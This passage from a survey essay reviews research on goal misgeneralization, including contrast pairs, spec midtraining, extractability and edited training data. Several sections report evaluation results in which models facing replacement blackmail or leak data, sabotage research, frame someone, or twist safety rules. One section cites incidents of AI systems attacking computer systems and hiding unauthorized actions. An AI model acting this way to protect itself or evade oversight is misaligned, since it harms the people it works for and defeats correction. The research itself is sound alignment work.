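Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI does, since more capable systems should be better at inventing rare situations that expose a wrong goal. Language models can already write their own test cases. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen 3.6-27B write pairs of moral dilemmas that differed in one key fact, such as whether the user had given the proper authorization. These are contrast pairs because that fact changes what the model ought to do.

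For each task, the model also wrote criteria for a good answer, one answer that met them and others that didn't. It then attempted both tasks in the pair, and the pair counted as difficult enough only if the model failed at least one criterion. This filter works roughly like an estimate of regret, because the successful answer shows that a better result was possible than the one the model achieved. An impossible task would have no successful answer, so it would not pass. The method produced 7,137 pairs.

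Fine-tuning on the model's best answers to these tasks lowered the rate of blackmail and other unethical acts from 79.1% to 3.8% on a test in which an email agent faces replacement. On a test of harmful requests, the average harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8. Both tests required the model to take a series of actions, whereas the training tasks were single questions. Fine-tuning guided by the same written principles, but on simpler prompts without pairs or the filter, resulted in a rate of 11.6% on the email test. The search for failures may partly explain the better result, but the two training sets also differed in their scenarios and in how the answers were chosen.

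The maze adversary got its reward from the game, and the oracle estimator took its maximum from a graph algorithm. In SIGMA, one model writes the tasks, sets the criteria, grades the answers and learns from the result. The only outside input is a written statement of principles. The search can therefore find cases where the model acts against its own judgement, but is much less likely to find cases where that judgement follows a proxy.

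## The case for teaching the reason behind the examples

A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level rules out running right as the goal, but it leaves open whether the agent should pursue a coin of another colour, or a picture of a coin on a wall. More examples could settle those questions, but others would remain. The fourth view is that designers should tell the system which goal they mean instead of trying to eliminate the alternatives one at a time.

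The proposal is mainly for language models, since a CoinRun agent can't read. It is attractive because a sentence can cover situations nobody has thought to build. The designer, like an editor of contrast pairs, has to know the intended goal but doesn't need to know the proxy. But a statement, unlike a contrast pair, doesn't penalize a model for following the proxy. The model could learn the stated reason as one more fact and otherwise behave as before.

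### Explanations in ambiguous prompts

An early test used prompts instead of training. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, 16 labeled texts and asked it to label a new one. In one prompt, every text labeled 1 was a positive film review and every text labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for either sentiment or subject. The model was tested only on texts where the two rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, so each answer showed which rule it had followed.

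The researchers paired the usual feature in several tasks with an alternative, such as length, punctuation or genre, then tried to steer the model towards the alternative. They used label words that named the feature ("short" and "long" instead of 0 and 1), an instruction, or a brief explanation after each example, such as that the answer was 1 because the review ended with an exclamation mark. For comparison, they added no words and instead replaced half the examples with ones in which the two features disagreed. The table shows how often two versions of GPT-3 followed the alternative feature, where 50% means no preference. Only the second version had been trained to follow instructions.

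| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples separate the features | 65.5% | 51.6% |

For text-davinci-002, the explanations worked better than the separating examples. The separating examples left it with almost no preference, even though eight of the sixteen contradicted its usual rule. For davinci, the separating examples worked slightly better than the explanations, and instructions didn't help.

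The averages don't show how much results varied between features. In natural language inference, label words raised text-davinci-002's use of genre (government documents or fiction) from 28.7% to 95.5%. But explanations raised its use of word overlap only from 39.2% to 42.3%, while separating examples raised it to 51.9%. When the model had a strong preference for sentiment, neither instructions nor contrary examples made it use punctuation instead. Si and colleagues conclude that such changes work best when the model has no strong bias against the intended feature, but designers most need help when it does have one.

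### Two values from the same cheeses

A prompt steers a model only while it is in the context. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) instead teaches the reasons during training. The method uses midtraining, a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on examples. In this stage, the model is trained on a large, varied set of synthetic documents that discuss the model spec, a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. Fine-tuning on demonstrations follows as usual.

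In the simplest experiment, the demonstrations were conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these preferences might value affordable things or American things, or might just like those cheeses. The researchers wrote two specs, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations. The first copy expressed a preference for affordable options in art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents expressed these values less strongly, so the conversations also contributed.

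This case has the same structure as the CoinRun table, with affordability and American origin in place of the coin and the right-hand end. Fine-tuning included no examples in the cells that separate the two values, and the documents determined how each copy generalized to those cells. However, the two values were tested separately, in different subject areas, so the results are little evidence of how either copy would choose between an expensive American product and a cheap foreign one.

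Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, using an email-agent test like the one in SIGMA. The agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that ends justify means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations with no tools or emails.

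Midtraining followed by fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Neither stage alone came close to these rates. The stronger baseline skipped the midtraining documents but fine-tuned on responses that included written reasoning about the spec. It lowered the rate to 48% for Qwen2.5-32B and 14% for Qwen3-32B, so Qwen3-32B got most of the improvement without midtraining.

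More fine-tuning data narrowed the gap further. The researchers increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the midtraining documents at 41 million tokens. On Qwen3-32B, the baseline with written reasoning caught up at the largest sizes, but by then both methods had brought misalignment close to zero and the test was too easy to show any remaining difference. Before that point, midtraining needed only about a tenth as many examples for similar results.

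The baseline that caught up was also trained on reasons, so its result doesn't show that enough examples make reasons unnecessary. Its examples contained the reasons, whereas midtraining put them in separate documents. Examples without written reasoning did worse than the combination at every size, and Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many of them to match it. Separate documents may also suit developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning, since they may not want to train that reasoning directly.

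Documents about a spec also tell the model what to do, so comparing results with and without them doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Li and colleagues came closer to isolating that effect by writing three specs around the same five rules. The first only stated the rules. The second explained the values behind them. The third divided the rules into more detailed subrules and was as long as the second. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

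Explanations and subrules both lowered the overall rate of misalignment. They differed more in how often models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify a harmful action. With bare rules, this happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B and 6% for Qwen3-32B. Subrules lowered those rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations to 2% and 0%. Explaining a rule's purpose presumably leaves a model less room to twist its wording, but more detailed wording evidently helps too.

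### Actions with and without reasons

Anthropic has used related methods on its Claude models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The untreated model misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

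Fine-tuning on cases that closely resembled the test, the obvious remedy, lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers generated scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, had the model respond, and trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to act unethically.

They then added instructions to the prompt while the model wrote its responses, and removed the instructions before training. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to operate openly and within established rules, and to leave final decisions to humans. With these instructions, the model was more likely to discuss ethics and values in its responses, rather than just ignore the chance to misbehave.

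| Training data | Size | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to a person facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is the best evidence for the effect of reasons. Both datasets used the same kind of scenario, and in both the model always declined to misbehave. The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

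Even so, the responses differed in more than their reasons. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account from Anthropic, describes the change as rewriting the responses to include deliberation about values. But Kutasov and colleagues report that the model wrote them under the added instructions, which also encouraged openness and deference. In one sample, the model refuses to falsify records and also plans to document the situation and object through proper channels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from demonstrating better actions.

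The last row of the table is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. In this dataset, a person asks for advice about a situation in which they could achieve something reasonable by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the model gives a careful answer. One user, for example, protects a power grid from cyberattacks and wants to let automated defenses act without human approval more often. The model never faces a dilemma of its own and never takes an action. Yet this training did as much good as the larger set of reasoned scenarios, with one twenty-eighth of the data. (The post's introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, but its later comparisons imply about 1%.)

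The advice and scenario datasets differ in topic, the model's role, length and how the responses were produced, so comparing them can't show that reasons caused the difference in results. A comparison within the advice data is more informative. To produce the final responses, Claude reviewed each draft alongside the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the draft to fit better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely below the untreated model's. The drafts already responded to the same dilemmas, and the model had written them under an instruction to follow the constitution. Discussing ethics was apparently not enough, and most of the improvement depended on the content of the discussion.

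The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior, ahead of models trained on either size of the scenario dataset. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on cases close to a test can therefore reduce misbehavior on that test without fixing the wider problem, as happened with the mouse when the cheese moved only within a small region.

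Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which lowered its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was higher here because the test was different and the model had less prior fine-tuning. The stories were useful because a narrator can describe why a character acts, and many of them were about ordinary difficult conversations rather than blackmail. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Broader variation also helped, even when it only added tools that the model had no use for.

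The researchers think principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that the two together appear to work best. But they don't regard reasons as a substitute for correct rewards, and they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit its scoring in environments that encourage it.

### When the effect fades

OpenAI got a much less encouraging result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compares three copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The first was trained on about 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose a good action and avoid a bad one, the second on as many documents in which the AIs choose the bad action, and the third on neither set. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

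On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the copies scored in the expected order. On a varied set of chat tests, the two midtrained copies usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the copy without midtraining. On one of them, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. When the models had to take actions over several steps, the three copies' average scores were indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may make alignment more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave.

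The study does not directly test model spec midtraining. The documents described why the AIs avoided the alternative action, but they did not explain a spec, and no alignment fine-tuning followed. In the cheese experiment, too, the documents had a weaker effect without the examples that followed. Differences in later training may also explain why Anthropic's improvement lasted and OpenAI's did not. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which would reinforce what the documents had taught, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training.

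Doubts have also come from inside Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update cites a growing need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

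By then Anthropic had applied the methods of *Teaching Claude Why* to every new production model since Opus 4.5. Lindsey's assessment concerns alignment training in general and doesn't compare models trained with and without reasons, so it doesn't show whether the incidents would have been worse without them. Still, the assessment is good grounds for not treating a near-zero score on a blackmail test as evidence about a model's behavior everywhere.

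### Reasons against contrary examples

If stated reasons could replace contrasting data, a model that had learned the reasons well should keep following them when a few examples conflict with them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which gives each voyage to a qualified crew according to rules such as who has had the fewest runs that year, or it can choose the cheapest crews. The charter never mentions cost, so the researchers could make the two motives lead to the same choice or different choices just by changing the crews' prices.

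They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of midtraining data built around documents describing one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the prices favored the same crew. When the charter and the prices later favored different crews, the copy trained on the charter motive followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy trained on the price motive chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As with the cheeses, the documents determined what the models learned from ambiguous examples, but this test put the two motives in direct conflict.

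The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. After this change, the copy trained on the charter followed it only 13% of the time, and the copy trained on profit chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The charter-trained copy also began to follow the charter less often as the cost of doing so rose.

This is consistent with statements being a weak training signal. The 164 contrary assignments are the only ones on which the motives lead to different scores, and all of them count against what the documents taught. So a small number of correct contrast examples could overcome a bad tendency from earlier training, but a few careless examples that reward the proxy could undo much careful explanation.

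Reasons should help most in situations that the examples leave out, and Baines and colleagues found a limited benefit there. They fine-tuned models on assignments that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. Models learned those five equally well whether or not they had seen documents about the charter. On the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% for GLM and from 26% to 37% for a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B.

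Many of the documents also contained worked examples of AIs following the charter. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two missing clauses with an equal amount of description, the benefit shrank for both models, so some of what the models seemed to learn from stated principles had come from the examples. The result was worse in a second experiment with an invented programming language, where models followed the undemonstrated rules less often as fine-tuning on the other rules continued.

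The effect of midtraining on the charter also depended on the kind of training that followed. With a Gemma 4 model, it increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignment without written reasoning. When the model did reason in writing, it often used the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

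The study is limited because most conditions had only one training run, the tasks were simple, and developers may have better methods than the published ones it followed. But its results agree with the others on the main point that stated reasons complement contrasting data and don't replace it. Stated reasons influence which goal a model learns from examples that fit several, and their effect partly extends to cases that no example covers. When even a small share of the examples distinguishes between the goals, those examples can override the stated reasons.

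This may also be hard to notice. After fine-tuning with the 164 contrary assignments, the charter-trained copy of GLM could still recite the charter, and in conversation it said it preferred following rules to making a profit about as often as the copy that actually put rules first.

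## How many distinguishing examples are enough

The 164 assignments that overturned the charter made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, and moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels was also enough to change most of the agents' behavior. But agents trained on random mixtures of mazes kept some proxies until about 10% of the levels separated the goals. BERT learned one proxy that failed about a tenth of the time in its training data.

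BERT used word overlap as a proxy for implication. It took "the lawyer followed the judge" to imply "the judge followed the lawyer" because both sentences contain the same words. In 10% of the training pairs with such overlap, the first sentence did not imply the second. Researchers can also tell who followed whom from BERT's internal representation, with more than 90% accuracy. So BERT relied on overlap even though it had a better feature available and some evidence for using it.

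To explain such cases, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that the outcome depends on how often the proxy fails in training and how much easier the proxy is to extract than the intended feature.

### Measuring extractability

Lovering and colleagues measure extractability by *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to communicate which examples have a feature. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the texts, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. The total cost is

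MDL = Σ −log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the current classifier gives to the correct label yᵢ for text xᵢ. An easily extracted feature has a low MDL because the classifier soon predicts it well.

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels, and encoding each one takes 1 bit when the classifier is guessing. For an easy feature, the classifier might need 10 labels before it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, for a minimum description length (MDL) of about 11 bits. For a hard one, it might need 50 labels to reach a probability of 0.8, for an MDL of about 66 bits. If the easy feature is the proxy and the hard one is the intended feature, the *relative extractability* of the intended feature is MDL(proxy) / MDL(intended), or about 0.17. A ratio below 1 means that the proxy is easier to extract.

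Lovering and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the proxy. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training sequences contradicted the proxy. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, which is far harder to detect (its MDL was about a thousand times the proxy's), the network kept making errors even when a large share of the sequences contradicted the proxy.

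They then fine-tuned several language models to recognize grammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the intended feature was that the verb agreed with its subject, and the proxy was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the proxy in place, so the changed sentence is a distinguishing example.

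For each pair, the researchers looked for the smallest share of distinguishing examples that a model needed to perform almost perfectly. This share tended to be smaller when the intended feature was easier to extract relative to the proxy. The rank correlation between relative ease and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a similar model with more pretraining), −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was much easier to extract than the proxy, models learned it without any distinguishing examples.

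These are correlations, and the researchers did not change a feature's extractability to see whether behavior changed. The language tests also omitted sentences with the intended feature but not the proxy, so a model could pass them by requiring both features. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to show agents levels with no coin at the right-hand end, but never levels with a coin somewhere else.

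### Learning from rewards

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested the same prediction for reinforcement learning. GPT-2 continued the opening of a film review, and another model scored how positive the text was. A positive continuation earned a high reward if the prompt contained the intended feature, and a negative one earned a high reward if it did not. In one task, the intended feature was a high rating at the start of the prompt, and the proxy was the word "review" after the rating.

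When training included no distinguishing examples, reward on prompts where the features disagreed was higher in tasks where the intended feature was relatively easy to extract. In the easiest tasks, GPT-2 needed no distinguishing examples to do well on prompts that contained only the proxy, but it did need them in the three tasks where the proxy was easier to extract.

| Intended feature | Proxy | Relative extractability | Share needed |
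|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Opening word "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | Opening dash | 0.19 | 50% |

Cruz and colleagues designed the last task to make the intended feature practically impossible to extract, and the apparent success at 50% is misleading. At that share, half of the training prompts contained only the proxy, a quarter contained both features and a quarter contained neither, so a model that always wrote a negative continuation would be right for 75% of them without counting any spaces. Reward on prompts with both features fell sharply, and the researchers suggest that GPT-2 had learned to always write negative continuations. More distinguishing examples had taught it to stop using the proxy, but not to use the intended feature.

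Training never included prompts with only the intended feature, and GPT-2 also had trouble with these. More evidence against the proxy clearly improved performance on them only in the rating task. In most of the other tasks, GPT-2 may have learned a separate response for each kind of prompt it had seen. Adding examples to one of the two empty cells in the CoinRun table therefore doesn't guarantee good behavior in the other.

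Larger GPT-2 models and a second set of tasks gave similar results. However, the researchers excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, and each task had only one proxy.

### Shares and numbers

A percentage leaves out the size of the dataset, which also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a neural network as a learner that looks for the shortest description of its training labels. For a dataset of N examples, a candidate rule costs

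L + N × D

bits, where L is the length of the rule itself and D is the average number of extra bits needed to correct its predictions for each example. A simple proxy has a small L, but it has a larger D if it sometimes fails. The learner should switch to the intended feature when N exceeds

(L_intended − L_proxy) / (D_proxy − D_intended)

Suppose the intended feature always gives the right answer and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the proxy. If there are two possible answers and the proxy fails in a share q of examples, its predictions cost −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits per example. The switch should then happen at these points:

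| Share where the proxy fails | Total examples needed | Distinguishing examples among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10% | about 2,130 | about 213 |
| 1% | about 12,400 | about 124 |
| 0.1% | about 87,700 | about 88 |

If distinguishing examples are rare, the learner needs far more total data but fewer distinguishing examples, because each exception to a nearly perfect rule takes many bits to encode. If there are none, both features predict perfectly, D is zero for both, and no amount of data will cause a switch.

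Marty and colleagues tested the theory with images of handwritten digits. The network had to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and the digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable cue. They estimated L with the same kind of code that Lovering's team used for extractability. Across experiments that varied the cues' reliability and complexity, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Real networks switched gradually, though, using some of both cues near the predicted point.

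Some images also carried a watermark that predicted the answer very well in training, but the network had to memorize many patterns to use it. As the dataset grew, the network relied more on the digit at first, then less once it had enough data to make learning the watermarks worthwhile. Adding data can therefore remove a simple proxy and then introduce a complicated one, unless the new data also include examples where the complicated one fails.

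A model can also rely on a proxy that is less reliable than the intended feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, showed an image classifier pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the answer. When the circle was larger, the classifier relied too much on the circle's colour, even if that colour was the less reliable cue. In related experiments on artificial data, linear models had little of this bias, a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more.

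### What pretraining adds

Pretraining can make an intended feature easier to extract, which should reduce the number of distinguishing examples needed in fine-tuning. In the terms of Marty's theory, the model needs less additional information to describe the feature. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports evidence for this in the dataset from which BERT learned to rely on word overlap.

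The MNLI training set has 393,000 sentence pairs. In 727 of them, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not imply it. Tu and colleagues trained models on this dataset and tested them on HANS, a collection of pairs for which word overlap is a poor guide to whether the premise implies the hypothesis. A BERT model without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than chance. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and the large version of RoBERTa scored 77.1%.

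To find out where this advantage came from, the researchers ranked the pairs that had no implication by word overlap and removed those with the most. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. Pretraining had helped the models learn from the exceptions in the data, but they still needed exceptions to learn from. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, the models had probably also learned from pairs with partial overlap.

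The exceptions also helped mainly with similar cases. HANS has three types of sentence pair, and 85% of the 727 exceptions belonged to a single type. BERT scored 75.8% on that type and 59.1% and 52.7% on the other two.

Pretraining did much less for another task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The proxy was again shared words, which fails for "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The training set of 364,000 pairs had 247 exceptions of this kind. On a test of similar pairs, BERT scored 36.1%, slightly worse than the version without pretraining. Models trained directly on such pairs struggled to reach 90% accuracy with 11,990 examples, but quickly reached 100% on HANS with the same number. The question pairs were longer and had more complicated grammar, so they were harder to learn from.

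The length of training also matters. BERT's accuracy on ordinary test pairs stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when accuracy on ordinary pairs levels off may stop before the model has learned from the exceptions.

Training on related tasks at the same time raised BERT's score on the difficult question pairs from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of this gain also depended on the exceptions. When Tu and colleagues removed 228 exceptions from the question dataset, the score fell to 38.2%. When they removed 228 random pairs instead, it fell only to 44.3%.

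### Post-training of current language models

Newer language models have had far more pretraining than BERT, so they might need fewer distinguishing examples. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They planted a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples and compared ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers with DPO and KTO, which learn from both good and bad answers. The table gives average accuracy with the pattern in 10% and then 90% of examples.

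| Pattern in the correct training answers | Fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math: contain certain common words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Math: always between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Documents: contain an irrelevant date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Documents: come from late in the passage | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Documents: always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

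Most changes in accuracy were small, and fine-tuning on math answers between 1 and 5 raised it. These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because adding a pointless date to a correct answer doesn't lower accuracy. Always responding "no answer" does lower it, and on that task, including 10% ordinary examples did not prevent the drop in fine-tuned models. The largest Llama model's accuracy fell the most, from 47.2% to 7.0%.

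*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) also found that larger models were no more resistant to spurious correlations than smaller ones. It fine-tuned models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters to recall facts about known people and to admit ignorance about unknown ones. Stronger spurious correlations in the data made the models worse at both.

Extractability may partly explain why the larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the habit of always choosing A, since they could easily work out the answers to the math questions. But Llama 3.1 8B, which picked up the habit, could also solve most of the questions. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a model's susceptibility has to be measured during training and cannot be inferred from its ability beforehand.

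A developer may have a few good examples, but none from the setting where the proxy causes trouble. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using such examples. In one experiment, they trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems like Africa and Mani's, in which the user's proposed answer is always correct. Their extra data showed the assistant correcting users who named the wrong capital city. In another, they trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice, as a stand-in for behavior wanted in only one context, and used about 300 examples of good answers to try to keep the model well behaved elsewhere.

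The good examples always made up less than 25% of the training data, and simply mixing them in did not prevent the unwanted behavior from spreading. Giving them more weight prevented it, but the models then learned the main task less well. A better method, though it still involved some trade-off, was to penalize the model whenever its predictions on the good examples moved away from those it had made before training. The penalty may work better because it uses the probability of every possible next word, while a sample answer shows only one acceptable choice.

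The subject of the examples mattered as well. The model stopped agreeing with wrong answers to divisor problems only when the examples corrected such answers, and corrections about capital cities did not have this effect. Azarbal and colleagues saw something similar in a toy task in which a model learned to assign colours to words and points. After they retrained it on new colours for words about positive emotions, it got every other category wrong. Adding examples with one word from another category usually fixed little beyond that word. With five words, the improvement generally spread to the rest of that category and to other categories.

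A small set of one-sided examples can also create a new proxy. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced a case in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. About 250 examples taught it to reject questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Either removing some of these examples or adding questions with true premises reduced the error, and models still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

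Murray and colleagues also searched for misplaced behavior in commercial models from late 2025 and found it in all of them. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it answered no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They could not inspect these models' training data, so the cause is uncertain, but the error looks much like Tülu 3's.

### Why the percentages differ

| Setting | Share of distinguishing examples | Outcome |
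|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agents | 2% of levels | Much less goal misgeneralization |
| Maze agents with random levels | About 1% to 10%, depending on the maze | Agents pursue the intended goal |
| Number sequences, features equally easy to extract | 0.1% | No errors |
| GPT-2, counting spaces | 50% | Proxy abandoned, intended feature not learned |
| BERT, word overlap | 0.2% with complete overlap | 62.5% on a test where chance is about 50% |
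| Llama, mostly trained to say "no answer" | 10% ordinary answers | 11% accuracy after fine-tuning |
| Gemma, agreeing with users | Under 25%, on another subject | Mixing them in is not enough |

These shares don't establish a general threshold, partly because they count different kinds of examples. A moved coin shows an agent both that the coin matters and that the right-hand end doesn't, whereas the GPT-2 examples showed only that the proxy could be wrong. The corrections about capital cities contradicted the model's habit of agreeing with users, but the model had learned that habit on a different subject.

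For a designer, how often the proxy fails among the examples where it is present is more useful than a percentage of the whole dataset. BERT's 727 exceptions were 0.2% of all its sentence pairs but a larger share of the pairs to which the overlap rule applied. Tülu 3's 250 false-premise examples were less than 0.03% of its 940,000 fine-tuning examples. They presumably had such an effect because the model rarely saw a question in the same form with a true premise.

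The timing of distinguishing examples also matters. Training on shuffled questions only partly repaired the models of Mishra and colleagues, even though A was the wrong answer to about three quarters of those questions. The CoinRun agents needed a far smaller share of distinguishing examples, but they had them from the start of training.

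## Whether models learn the intended feature or only the edited one

Suppose a caption describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It follows that the two children near the lady are eating something. An editor can make that statement false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". Training on many edits of the first kind rewards a classifier for comparing verbs but not for counting children, because the number stays the same when the answer changes. The number also affects whether the statement is true, but these edits don't distinguish it from a proxy.

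Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use this example to explain why experiments with edited data had given mixed results. The example exposes a gap in the argument for contrast pairs. A rule that ignores the edited feature gets only half the pairs right, but a rule that gets them all right may still use only part of the intended feature. If the intended feature c has several parts and editors change only one, the other parts are grouped with the proxies in s, and training teaches the model to ignore them too.

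### A linear model of incomplete edits

Joshi and He work this out for a simple learner. The answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example is a list of numbers in two groups. The *robust features* x_r, which together make up the intended feature, have the same relationship to the answer everywhere. The *spurious features* x_s are proxies, whose relationship to the answer can change after training. In the training data, both follow the answer:

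x_r = yμ_r + noise, x_s = yμ_s + noise

Here μ_r and μ_s describe how strongly each feature follows the answer. The learner chooses weights w that minimize the average squared difference between w·x and y. With unlimited data, the solution is

w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

If the noise has variance 1 and μ_r and μ_s each have length 1, the weights are μ_r/3 on the robust features and μ_s/3 on the spurious ones. The learner relies on both groups equally because it can't distinguish them. The best predictor that ignores the spurious features has weights μ_r/2 on the robust ones.

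An edit adds a vector z to an example and flips its answer. The ideal edit is z = [−2yμ_r, 0], which moves the robust features to values typical of the new answer and leaves the spurious features unchanged. With the edited copies added, half of the examples labeled +1 are originals, whose spurious features average μ_s, and half are edited negatives, whose spurious features average −μ_s. These averages cancel, so the spurious features no longer predict the answer, and least squares gives exactly the ideal weights.

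If editors change only some of the robust features, the unedited ones cancel in the same way as the spurious ones, and their weight also falls to 0. The edited features have weight μ₁/(1 + s), where μ₁ is their part of μ_r and s = ‖μ₁‖² is their share of the squared signal. If editors change one of four equally strong robust features, s is 1/4.

Joshi and He compare predictors on a test in which the spurious features are pure noise, measuring the average squared difference from the ideal predictor's output. This error is 1/6, or about 0.17, without augmentation and 1/2 + s/(1 + s) − s with incomplete edits. They conclude that augmentation with incomplete edits increases the error when s is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767.

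The published proof contains a slip. It treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test, although in the model both follow the answer. With that correlation included, the error is

(1 − s) / (2(1 + s))

which is larger than 1/6 only when s is below 1/2. For s = 1/4 it is 0.75/2.5, or 0.30, whereas the published formula gives 0.45. The conclusion therefore holds with a lower threshold. Editing one of four robust features leaves the predictor nearly twice as far from the ideal as no editing at all, and editing two of the four breaks even.

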